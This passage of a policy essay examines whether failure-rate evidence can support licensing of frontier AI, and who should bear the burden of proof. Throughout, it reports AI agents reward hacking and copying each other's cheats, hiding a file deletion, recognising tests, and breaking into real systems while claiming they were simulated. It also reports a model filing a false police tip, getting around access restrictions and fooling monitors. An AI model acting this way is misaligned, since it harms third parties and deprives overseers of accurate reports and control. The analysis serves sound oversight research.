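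## Which parts of the argument carry over to frontier AI

Utah could apply simple statistics to its acne pilot because the AI did only one job. Each prescription was a separate trial, and a doctor could judge whether it was safe. A frontier model may write a wedding speech for one user and change payroll software for another, so a single failure rate for the model is much harder to interpret.

Waymo's crash record is informative because five conditions hold on city streets. Miles are a common unit of exposure, and human drivers provide a benchmark. The cars' future driving resembles their past driving. Hardly anyone on the road is trying to make a car fail, and a crash harms only people at the scene. AI models meet some of these conditions in narrow uses, but general-purpose models often don't meet several of them.

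### Choosing a unit of exposure

AI companies can count messages, finished tasks or runs. A user who asks for a recipe may be finished in ten seconds, while an AI agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out a task by itself) may take thousands of actions in a single run. In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described cybersecurity tests in which a single run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours.

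If an agent has a one in a million chance of doing damage with each action and takes 5,000 actions in a run, it will do damage in about one run in 200. A company could honestly publish either figure, but most readers would find the first more reassuring.

A combined failure rate can also change because the mix of uses changes, even if the model stays the same. If a model fails in one chat in 10 million and one agent run in 10,000, and agent runs make up 1% of its use, it fails about 1.1 times per million uses. If agent runs grow to 10% of its use, the rate rises to about 10 per million, although the model is no worse at either job. Officials can avoid this problem by asking for a separate rate for each kind of work. A narrow service such as prescription renewal already has a natural unit for counting failures, the individual renewal.

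### A billion uses a day

By the 3/n rule, about 3 million independent trials without a failure support the claim, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below one in a million. If people used the model a billion times a day, there could still be up to 1,000 failures a day on average. A company would need about 3 billion trials without a failure to support a claim of at most one a day.

A popular AI model accumulates exposure quickly, but checking its results is slow. Waymo took years to accumulate its miles, while a service with a billion daily uses reaches 3 million uses in just over four minutes. A car's sensors register a collision, but a wrong answer about a medicine can look just like a right one. If reviewers spent five minutes on each of 3 million answers, they would need 250,000 hours, or a year's work for about 125 people.

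A company can use software to check the answers, but the software will miss some failures. If it catches only one failure in ten, 3 million trials without an alarm support an upper limit of one failure per 100,000 answers. At a billion answers a day, that limit allows up to 10,000 failures a day.

### Comparing AI with people

Positive risk balance requires a human activity for the AI to replace, and some AI services have one. Utah, for example, can compare the AI's prescription renewals with doctors' renewals for the same kinds of patients, using the same definition of an error.

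The comparison is harder for agents that do office work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several programming teams. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. Human programmers make this mistake too, but unless we know how often, we can't tell whether the agent is more dangerous than the employee it might replace. Researchers could measure how often people make it by giving them the same tasks.

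Some AI activity does not replace anything people did. An agent that fills in forms on thousands of random websites is not doing a job that a company would have hired people to do, so any harm it causes is additional. The same is true if a model helps someone cause harm that they could not have caused alone. In these cases, the risk from using the model should be compared with the risk from not having it, or from having a more restricted version.

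### Cheating in 25 scenarios

On 1 December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One of its 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, in which an agent passes a task's checks while violating the task's intent. According to Faisal, the benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. The published rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

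OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Two Google models from November fell between them, Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen at 18.6%. Every model faces the same scenarios, so the results are useful for comparing them. A business choosing an agent for similar work has good reason to prefer one that cheats in 0.8% of runs.

That rate applies to scenarios Gray Swan chose that give an agent an opportunity to cheat. Many everyday requests offer none, so the rate does not mean that GPT-6.2 Astra cheats in eight of every 1,000 ordinary tasks. If one ordinary task in 500 offers such an opportunity, and the model cheats in 0.8% of those tasks and no others, it cheats in 16 ordinary tasks per million. If one task in 20 offers an opportunity, it cheats in 400 per million. Both shares are hypothetical, and the test result can't be converted into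 a rate for ordinary use without a measured share.

The true rate could also be higher than the test suggests, because users will create opportunities that the testers did not think of. Even if the 25 scenarios were a random sample of all situations and a model never cheated in any of them, it could still be prone to cheating in about 11% of situations. Repeating each scenario five times does little to reduce that figure, just as reruns on one street reveal little about other streets.

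Models also cheat outside Gray Swan's scenarios. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found cheating in all of its capability evaluations (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*). But the rate depends heavily on the details of the test. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models the same 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The models' tendency to cheat was 33.0% with no instruction against cheating and 8.5% under the strictest warning, although a warning increased it in four models. A company could therefore get a much lower figure by adding a warning that its customers would never write.

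Figures from actual use avoid this problem if the company can collect them. hugobowne's *Reckless Agentic Behavior* summarises Anthropic's results for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. In monitored use, the model got around a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of its responses. In tests built to provoke destructive actions, it took them 18% to 25% of the time. These are different behaviours, so the gap does not measure how much the tests exaggerate. A rate of 0.01% is also not negligible, since it would allow up to 100,000 cases in a billion responses.

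### Models that recognise a test

A test is also a poor guide to ordinary use if the model recognises the test and behaves differently as a result. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately gave its diesel cars software that detected laboratory tests and reduced emissions only then. An AI model, however, can learn to recognise a test without anyone intending it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Haiku 4.5 gives an example in a passage that Willison quotes. Anthropic used three groups of extreme scenarios to test whether a model would commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for a financial crime. In all three, the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. Anthropic suspected that it also recognised the test when it did not mention it, so the company did not trust the results and left most of them out of the card.

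Suppose a model passes 3 million trials but recognises 90% of them as tests. Only the other 300,000 are evidence about how it behaves when it thinks a situation is real, so the upper confidence bound on its failure rate rises from one in a million to one in 100,000. In practice the testers could not do this calculation, because they would not know which trials the model had recognised.

A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. Anthropic's September 2026 study examined cybersecurity exercises in which Claude models had to find a hidden piece of data on a fictional network. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In one exercise, Claude Mythos 5 broke into a real company's database while repeatedly writing that its surroundings were simulated.

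The researchers then reran the model from points partway through the record and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real did not meaningfully change what the model did, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. They also showed the same computer outputs, without the earlier part of the exercise, to separate copies of the model, which were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Anthropic inferred that the model had interpreted the evidence in a way that let it continue the task.

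When Anthropic recreated the exercise as a true simulation, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time and two newer models about 30%. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation, so the test can't show whether they would have acted the same way against a real company. The improvement is encouraging, but a regulator could not treat 30%, or any figure derived from it, as the rate of harmful actions in real use.

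### Incidents and the search for them

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes cases in which Claude models used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits on a tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal.

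On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a tip through a sensitive form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, claiming to remember someone near the scene who matched the description. The model had been working through example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It had been told not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the instructions did not rule out submitting forms. The police system flagged the tip as spam, and it never reached the homicide investigators.

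Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October. The department called the delay "unacceptable". An official counting known incidents before Anthropic searched its records would have missed this one.

Anthropic turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations. Access will stay off until the company confirms that its new monitoring software reliably catches such behaviour, according to *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026). The software blocked every case in the report, but Anthropic already knew about those cases, so this is weaker evidence than catching new ones would be. As with Waymo's return to freeways in June, Anthropic itself decides when the evidence is good enough.

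Rijo also notes that Anthropic did not publish the number of incidents, the number of transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did) it had reviewed, or the share of runs affected. Even with those numbers, the rate would depend on which transcripts Anthropic searched. For example, by July Anthropic had found three of the more serious break-ins during the cybersecurity exercises by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, or one per 47,000. A fourth was in transcripts that the scan had missed. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe, which makes the rate one per 120 million.

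Most of the transcripts in the larger search showed no sign of internet access, so a break-in was hardly possible in them. The 2,500-fold difference between the two searches therefore does not mean that the models became that much safer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that when AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a cybersecurity test, the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five (95% confidence interval roughly 11% to 35%). A meaningful break-in rate has to count only runs in which the model could reach outside systems.

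Outsiders detect few AI failures on their own. Fortune (2026) reports that none of the organisations in the first three incidents had noticed the intrusion before Anthropic contacted them. Austin's school district, by contrast, had cameras on its buses and could count Waymo's violations without the company's help. If a regulator relied on complaints about AI, the company whose failures were hardest to notice would appear to have the best record.

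The method of inspection matters too. In logs from one cybersecurity benchmark, NIST, the US government's standards institute, found cheating in only 0.3% of cases. Kouremetis read 1,518 records individually and found cheating in 37.1% of successful runs under ordinary instructions. Across all those runs, successful or not, models passed by cheating about 15% of the time, roughly 50 times NIST's figure. They passed 41.5% of tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. Different models and test conditions may explain part of the gap. NIST warns that its figures show what its tool detected, not an absolute claim about any model.

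Testers can measure how often a monitor detects failures by planting ones that can be recognised automatically. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds detectable opportunities for cheating into computer tasks, because human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable. If a company's monitor caught 80 of 100 planted cheats, officials could adjust its other results for a 20% miss rate. But the monitor might do worse on unfamiliar kinds of failure. One type of monitor that Anthropic tested would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in because it accepted the model's written reasoning that the surroundings were simulated.

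Public reports have the opposite weakness, since they may count many failures but have no denominator. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 unverified user reports of misbehaving agents, of which an AI classifier rated 121 severe. These reports can give an authority reason to investigate, which is enough to meet a burden of production. But they can't show whether agents are becoming more dangerous, because the number of reports may also rise as more people use agents or as complaining about them becomes popular.

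### Forecasting failures that have not happened

Counting only passes and failures wastes information, because a model may have come close to failing a trial that it passed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a way to use this information. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same request can produce a safe answer many times and then a dangerous one. The paper calls the chance that a request produces a certain unwanted behaviour the request's elicitation probability. If the behaviour is a specific piece of text, testers can calculate this probability from the probabilities the model assigns to each word, even if the text never appears. For broader behaviours, they can estimate it by sampling many answers.

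The forecast uses only the requests with the highest elicitation probabilities. Let p(n) be the highest elicitation probability testers would expect to find among n requests. The study finds that −log p(n) shrinks roughly as a power of n, so each tenfold increase in requests multiplies −log p(n) by about the same factor. Testers estimate that factor from their sample and extend the trend to the number of requests they expect in deployment.

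For example, suppose the riskiest of 1,000 requests has a one in 100 million (10⁻⁸) chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest of 10,000 has a one in a million (10⁻⁶) chance. The size of the exponent has shrunk from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75. If it shrinks by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in requests, it will be 4.5 at 100,000 requests, a chance of about one in 32,000, and about 3.4 at a million, or one in 2,400. Testers who saw no failure in 10,000 trials could still predict that some requests in a large deployment would be much more dangerous.

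The study's forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many requests as were sampled. To forecast for a billion requests without going beyond that range, testers would need a sample of about a million. They would also have to repeat the sampling and forecasting for a new version of the model.

The method assumes that future requests come from the same mix as the sample. If parents provided the test requests and chemists later used the model, the forecast could be badly wrong. Testers also have to name the behaviour in advance, and nobody is likely to have listed "false tip to a murder inquiry" before July 2026. A long agent run is harder to forecast than a single answer, because its outcome depends on thousands of steps and on the websites or programs the agent meets. The forecast is most useful for known dangers in answers to ordinary users, where it can give an earlier warning than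 counting failures.

### People who want the system to fail

Most people on the road want to avoid a crash, although pedestrians sometimes step in front of robotaxis as a joke. Some AI users, however, want dangerous help and will keep changing their requests until they get it, so a failure rate per use is a poor measure of safety against them.

Gray Swan runs public competitions in which participants try to make models break their rules. It reported that in the competition that ended on 27 November 2026, the most resistant model failed in 0.3% of attempts and the least resistant in 11.4%. At a 0.3% failure rate, someone making 1,000 independent attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because a determined person learns from each refusal and may share a success with others, while some requests may never succeed however often people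 try.

Growth in ordinary use can hide misuse. If the number of harmless requests doubles, the share of requests that lead to deliberate harm falls by nearly half, even though just as many attackers succeed. A company that cited that lower percentage in response to evidence of misuse would be making the same mistake as one that cited its total crash rate in response to evidence about road closures.

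The condition is easier to meet when a company controls who uses the model. A hospital, for example, could restrict an AI system to its own staff and log their requests. An agent that reads email or web pages would still process text from strangers, some of whom might want to mislead it. For systems open to everyone, knowing how much time and skill a determined team needs to defeat the safeguards is more useful than knowing how often the average user gets a harmful answer.

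### Failures that spread

A car crash usually injures a few people, and the next crash is a separate event even when the same software fault causes both. But a single run of an AI agent can have many victims. During its exercise, Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public library that programmers use. Fortune reports that it was available for about an hour and that 15 real systems installed it.

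Agents can also copy each other's failures. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% did so if the cheat they saw had been accepted. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents cheated. The effect carried over to a new task, where the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had previously seen a cheat accepted and 32% among those that had seen no teammates' work.

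In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. If a company tested agents one at a time and found a rate of 2%, it might expect about five cheats in a network of that size, but the real number could be far larger if cheating spread from the first few. The agents would also not be independent trials, so one network run without cheating would be weaker evidence of safety than 256 separate tests.

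An average failure rate doesn't show whether failures are clustered. A service with 365,000 failures a year could have 1,000 every day or all of them in one afternoon. The difference hardly matters if each failure is a misspelled invoice, but if each one shuts down a different company's computers, having them all at once would be much worse, because nobody would have enough staff to make the repairs.

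The condition holds better when an agent works alone, can't change outside systems and can do only a limited amount before a person checks. Anthropic's break-ins each involved a single agent, and the company believes they would not have happened if the exercises had been isolated from the internet as intended.

### Minor harms and catastrophes

Averages are a good guide to frequent, minor harms. If a company's agent makes an accounting error in 1% of tasks, a random sample of 10,000 tasks will measure the rate to within about 0.2 percentage points. The company can compare this rate with that of its human accountants, check whether a new version has improved, and compensate the customers who lost money. The reasoning about Waymo's injury crashes carries over almost unchanged to these harms, as long as someone checks the sampled tasks carefully.

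Rare catastrophes are different because a clean record can be very long and still leave an unacceptable risk. The table assumes a billion uses a day, perfect detection and a constant, independent risk with each use.

| Time without a catastrophe | Clean uses | Upper bound per use | Catastrophes a year at that bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 4 minutes | 3 million | 1 in a million | 365,000 |
| One day | 1 billion | 3 in a billion | About 1,100 |
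| One year | 365 billion | 8 in a trillion | 3 |
| Ten years | 3.65 trillion | 0.8 in a trillion | 0.3 |

At 95% confidence, a year without a catastrophe does not rule out an average of three a year. This figure does not depend on the volume of use, because ten times as many uses would make the upper bound per use ten times lower but create ten times as many chances of a catastrophe. To support a limit of one per century in this way, a company would need 300 clean years with the same model.

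A company therefore has to support a claim about catastrophic harm mainly with other evidence. It might show that the model lacks the ability to cause the harm, that it can't reach the systems it would need, or that its safeguards withstand skilled attackers. Anthropic (2025) used this kind of argument to conclude that its models from that summer did not pose a significant risk of actions that would contribute to a later catastrophe. The argument covered only harm caused largely by the models' own actions, not deliberate misuse by people.

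Minor failures can also be a warning. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the view that cheating when little is at stake suggests worse behaviour when the stakes are higher. The cybersecurity break-ins partly support this. Anthropic had already seen milder forms of the same recklessness and biased reasoning in its models, including one that justified price-fixing in a business exercise, but its checks before release did not reveal how severe the problem was. The milder cases were a good reason to test the models with access to real systems, but they could not show how much damage the models would do there.

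## Who should have to prove what in licensing frontier AI

A clean record can't show that a catastrophe is unlikely, so a licensing rule has to specify what other evidence the developer must present, whether officials must see it before release, and whether they must decide for or against the developer if the evidence leaves them in doubt.

### The affirmative safety proposal

*Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes that regulators name kinds of harm and set a risk limit for each, and that developers of high-risk AI show regulators that their activities keep the risks below those limits. The developer has both the burden of production and the burden of persuasion. The paper's examples include limits of one in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons and for widespread loss of control, one in 10,000 for misinformation that threatens democratic institutions, and one in 1,000 for a sudden economic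 shock.

The proposal borrows from nuclear power, where designers must show that they expect damage to a reactor's core less than once in 10,000 years. Its example limits for AI don't specify a period of time. If the limit is one in 100,000 for each model and companies release 50 models a year, the risk could add up to about 1% over 20 years. If it is a yearly limit for the whole industry, the total over the same period is about 0.02%.

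Nuclear engineers can also estimate the risk of core damage from the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies. Nobody has comparable figures for the parts of an AI model, so any risk estimate in a developer's application would depend heavily on judgment.

### What a safety case would contain

A safety case for a frontier model starts with a claim about a stated use. For example, a developer might claim that its model, available only through the developer's website, raises the yearly chance of a biological attack by less than one in 100,000. The safety case then divides this claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each.

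Suppose the developer argues that there is at most a one in 10 chance that the model could give a capable group decisive help. The developer also estimates a one in 100 chance that the group gets past the filters on dangerous answers, and a one in 100 chance that monitoring staff then miss the group. Multiplying these invented figures gives one in 100,000, which just meets the limit.

The multiplication works only if the safeguards fail independently. Someone who steals the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can run the model without filters or monitoring, so testing the filters would not reveal the risk from theft. If the yearly chance of such a theft by a capable group is one in 1,000, theft alone creates a risk of one in 10,000, ten times the limit.

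*Affirmative safety* divides the technical evidence into three kinds. Behavioural evidence comes from a model's outputs, including its answers to testers who try to make it misbehave. In one test, called sandwiching, a novice trains a model by giving it feedback. An expert then checks whether the model learned the task or just how to produce answers that look right to the novice. The test matters because developers increasingly have to supervise models that know more than they do. But behavioural evidence is weak if the model recognises the tests.

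Cognitive evidence comes from inside the model. The paper suggests giving inspectors perhaps 100 models, an unknown number of which follow instructions only when they infer that someone is watching. All of them behave identically on the chosen test questions, so the inspectors have to find the deceptive ones from their internal workings. If 20 were deceptive and the inspectors found them all, their method could still miss up to about 14% of such models, at 95% confidence. It might also do worse on a model that became deceptive by accident, since researchers made these 20 deceptive on purpose.

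Developmental evidence comes from how the developer built the model. The strongest such evidence would be a mathematical proof that a training method produces only safe models, but nobody has such a method for frontier AI. In 2024 the paper also found no research on model internals that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that "we still only understand a tiny fraction" of what happens inside models, according to The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026).

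The paper also calls for evidence about the company's operations, such as its information security, safety culture and capacity to respond to emergencies. Since Anthropic took 72 days to discover that its model had sent a false tip to the police, a regulator might want to see a drill in which staff have to find a planted incident and shut the model down.

A safety case should also specify what would invalidate it. A case for a chatbot, for example, wouldn't cover the same model with access to a company's payment system.

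### Why the burden might fall on developers

Like Waymo, AI developers hold most of the evidence, which is a good reason to give them the burden of production. Holding the evidence doesn't determine who should have the burden of persuasion, because a company could hand over every record and still leave officials unsure.

Companies also control the design of their models. A company that has to persuade officials of its model's safety has a reason to keep good logs, isolate its tests from the internet and build models that are easier to inspect. If officials have to prove that a model is dangerous instead, a company could benefit from a model that nobody understands.

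A developer also gains from release, which makes it a poor judge of its own evidence. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that each of the three leading developers has abandoned or worked around some of its safety commitments in the past two years.

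Most sellers gain from selling, however, and the law usually lets them sell first and pay for any harm afterwards. That approach fails if the harm is irreversible and too large for any company to pay for. An engineered pandemic could kill millions of people, and a court could not undo the deaths or collect enough money from the developer to compensate for them. This is the best reason to make a developer persuade officials before release, because wrongly releasing a model that could enable such harm would do far more damage than wrongly delaying it.

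The same argument is much weaker for some other harms on the paper's list. If a model makes hiring more discriminatory, officials can measure the effect, order changes and compensate people. Delay still hurts those who miss out on jobs in the meantime, but the authority does not have to prevent every mistake in advance. A prior approval rule for frontier AI is therefore easier to defend if it covers a few catastrophic risks than if it covers everything a model might do.

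### Objections to approval before release

The Patriot Post, a conservative US outlet, doubts that the government can tell which models are safe. It points out that officials have decades of evidence about plane crashes and drug reactions, while Amodei himself warns that more intelligent models are better at deceiving tests. An approval rule would amount to a ban if no evidence could satisfy the regulator.

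A rule that demanded proof of complete safety would give companies no clear target. A regulator could avoid this problem by specifying in advance the tests, the resources attackers would have, and the result needed to pass. Passing would not prove that the model was safe, so officials would have to accept some remaining risk. Moving the burden to the government would not reduce the uncertainty either, and it would allow companies to release models that nobody understood.

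In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) expects judgments about risk to be disputed because the science is so immature. He would still rather let the government block models than trust companies to weigh their own risks. But he prefers limiting the computing power companies may use for AI research to making permission depend on better safety measures. Officials can measure computing power without deciding whether a model is safe, though a limit would hold back careful and careless companies alike.

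Another objection is that delay withholds benefits. If a new model would lead to medicines that save, hypothetically, 100,000 lives a year, a four-month delay would result in about 33,000 more deaths. The delay would still save lives overall, but only if the developer used the time to reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills 100 million people by more than about one in 3,000.

Some restrictions are less burdensome than others, and the length of a pause is a poor guide to its burden or its benefit. Amodei proposes that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build later ones, though customers could use the model in the meantime. Lifland estimates, with high uncertainty, that this would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait and has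 delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland estimates that the 14-day wait, if kept up as AI research speeds up, would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four, while the training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, objects that Amodei's plan would protect large companies from competition. He calls it "regulatory capture" in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) because big laboratories can absorb fixed costs that start-ups can't. If a safety case cost $5 million, it would be 0.1% of a large company's $5 billion revenue but half of a start-up's $10 million budget. Sacks adds that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

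Exempting small companies answers most of this. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes rules only for developers that have used at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. But a small model can be dangerous, particularly if people can download it and remove its safeguards. Sacks also objects to the threshold legislators may choose. He warned in October that a draft bill with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations would eventually cover much smaller companies, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). ARI would have the regulator review its threshold regularly, since better methods let developers get the same abilities from less computing.

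Approval rules in the US may also conflict with the First Amendment, which makes it very hard for the government to require permission before someone publishes. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court allowed a state to review films in advance only if the censor had the burden of proof and went to court promptly. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that export licensing of encryption code violated the First Amendment, though the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. If judges treated a model's weights as speech, they could strike down a law that made developers prove safety before publishing the weights.

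Governments can still regulate what software does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that code can be speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted the program's function. A rule about whether a model can help someone make a pathogen would also target function, unlike a rule about political opinions in the model's output. Courts have not settled whether model weights count as speech. Congress could reduce the legal risk by requiring officials to justify any long restriction before a judge.

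The last objection is that rules for models may regulate the wrong thing. A model that only writes recipes is much less dangerous than the same model with access to a bank's computers. Governor Gavin Newsom made a similar argument in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, a California bill that would have barred releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. He objected that the bill covered only the largest models and did not account for whether they were used in high-risk settings.

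For many harms he was right, and an authority should regulate the bank's use of the model instead. But some dangers depend mainly on what the model can do and who can get hold of it. Someone who steals a model to make a weapon will not apply for permission to use it in a high-risk setting. Regulating only public release also leaves a gap, because a company's employees and agents may use a dangerous model internally for months before its release. A safety case can cover both the model and its use if approval applies only to the access, tools and safeguards described in the case.

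### The laws in December 2026

California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier AI, and the European Union imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models. None of them requires developers to get official approval before releasing a model.

| Law | Publish | Report | Independent audit | Prove safety before release | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Critical incidents, normally within 15 days | No | No | In force since January 2026 |
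| New York RAISE Act | Safety framework | Critical incidents within 72 hours | No | No | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Safety framework | Safety incidents | Every year from 2028 | No | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| EU duties for the most capable models | Summary of training data | Serious incidents | No yearly audit, but model evaluations | No approval, but must assess and mitigate risks | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |

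SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The state can penalize developers that break their own published frameworks, but it has to prove the violation. A company with a weak framework can therefore comply by following it. New York's law works similarly, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the Illinois law as the first in a US state to require yearly independent audits of these developers. An auditor can find that a company ignored its framework, but Illinois does not require the company to convince anyone that its model is safe.

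The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is capable enough to pose systemic risks, though the developer may present evidence to the contrary. Unless it rebuts the presumption, the developer must evaluate the model, reduce those risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice must also give the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, a report explaining why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. This report is close to a safety case, but the developer can release the model without the office's agreement. The European Commission can later require changes or have the model withdrawn.

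ARI argues that no existing law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. This fairly describes the three state laws, but it is too strong if it includes the EU. Developers there have a legal duty to mitigate systemic risks, although the Commission has to find fault with their measures before it can penalize them.

### Federal restrictions without a licensing law

In August 2026 ARI said that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". News reports confirm that the administration had restricted several models, but they don't show a regular practice.

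O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reports for the Associated Press that in June Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline days after unveiling them, to comply with a federal directive that blocked foreign nationals from using them. About two weeks later, the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a small group of cybersecurity defenders and infrastructure providers. That month OpenAI also limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers approved by the administration, at the administration's request, and expected to release it more widely within weeks.

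These episodes involved three models from two companies in one month. ARI's earlier article gives only the June restrictions as evidence of what it calls a "de facto frontier AI licensing scheme". Saying that the administration had restricted some releases would have been safer than saying that it did so regularly.

The complaint about unspecified criteria has more support. That June, an executive order set up voluntary federal vetting of advanced models for up to 30 days before release, but officials had not finished working out the process when they imposed the restrictions. A developer that doesn't know what officials want can't choose the right tests or tell whether it has passed. It may regain permission through negotiation, but its competitors and the public learn nothing about the standard of proof.

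OpenAI said it did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default. On 29 September, the leading laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. Congress had passed no new law by early December.

### ARI, Amodei and Sacks

ARI's blueprint would have the federal government set minimum standards for developers' safety frameworks in five areas: weapons such as biological and nuclear ones, cyberattacks, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation, and models that act outside human control. Government examiners would test the models and check whether each developer followed its framework and whether the framework was adequate. Private examiners could later take over some of the compliance checks, but the government would always judge whether a framework was adequate.

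The blueprint assigns the burden of proof differently in ordinary disputes and in emergencies. If someone disputes whether a safeguard is adequate, development or deployment stops until the dispute is resolved, so unresolved doubt counts against the developer. This rule would need a deadline, or an examiner could stop a model indefinitely by leaving a question open.

In an emergency, senior officials could order an immediate halt, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. They would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. In US administrative law, that usually means enough evidence for a reasonable person to accept the conclusion, a lower standard than more likely than not. The government would therefore bear the burden of persuasion but could meet it with limited evidence.

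In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that good choices by developers and governments can make the risks of AI very small, and he opposes a general pause. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that he wants developers to assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or testers they license would then examine the model, and independent evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees. The government could block training, internal use or release if a model posed "an unacceptable risk to the public".

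That phrase suggests that the government would have to show the risk. But Lifland also quotes Amodei on blocking models that reach certain levels of capability "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". Under that rule, a model that reached the capability level would stay blocked until its developer showed that its safeguards had improved too. The Patriot Post reads the plan that way and objects that the government could stop a model without showing an imminent danger. The two versions give opposite results when the evidence is unclear, so legislators would have to choose between them.

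Sacks rejects approval before release. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* reports that he thinks public fear of AI is "becoming a panic". Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks would rely on product liability instead of pre-release approval. People who were harmed would sue, and would usually have to prove that the product was defective and caused their injury.

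Proving a defect can be very hard when the company holds the records. New EU product liability rules, which cover software and apply from 9 December 2026, ease that burden. Courts must presume a defect if a company refuses to disclose evidence that a judge has ordered it to produce. They must also do so if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the injured person shows that a defect is likely. Congress could adopt similar presumptions without creating an approval system.

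ARI and Amodei would keep liability too. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as wanting regulation "in addition to" existing liability rules, and ARI would not let compliance protect a company from lawsuits. They disagree with Sacks about whether the government should be able to act before anyone is harmed.

A mandatory test settles that disagreement only if its result has consequences. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed framework that requires a federal evaluation before release but gives the evaluator no power to block the model. Developers could also release a model if the evaluator missed the deadline. They would have to submit their models for testing but would not have to convince anyone that the models were safe, and a model could be released before an understaffed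 agency had finished evaluating it.

### Three cases under the competing rules

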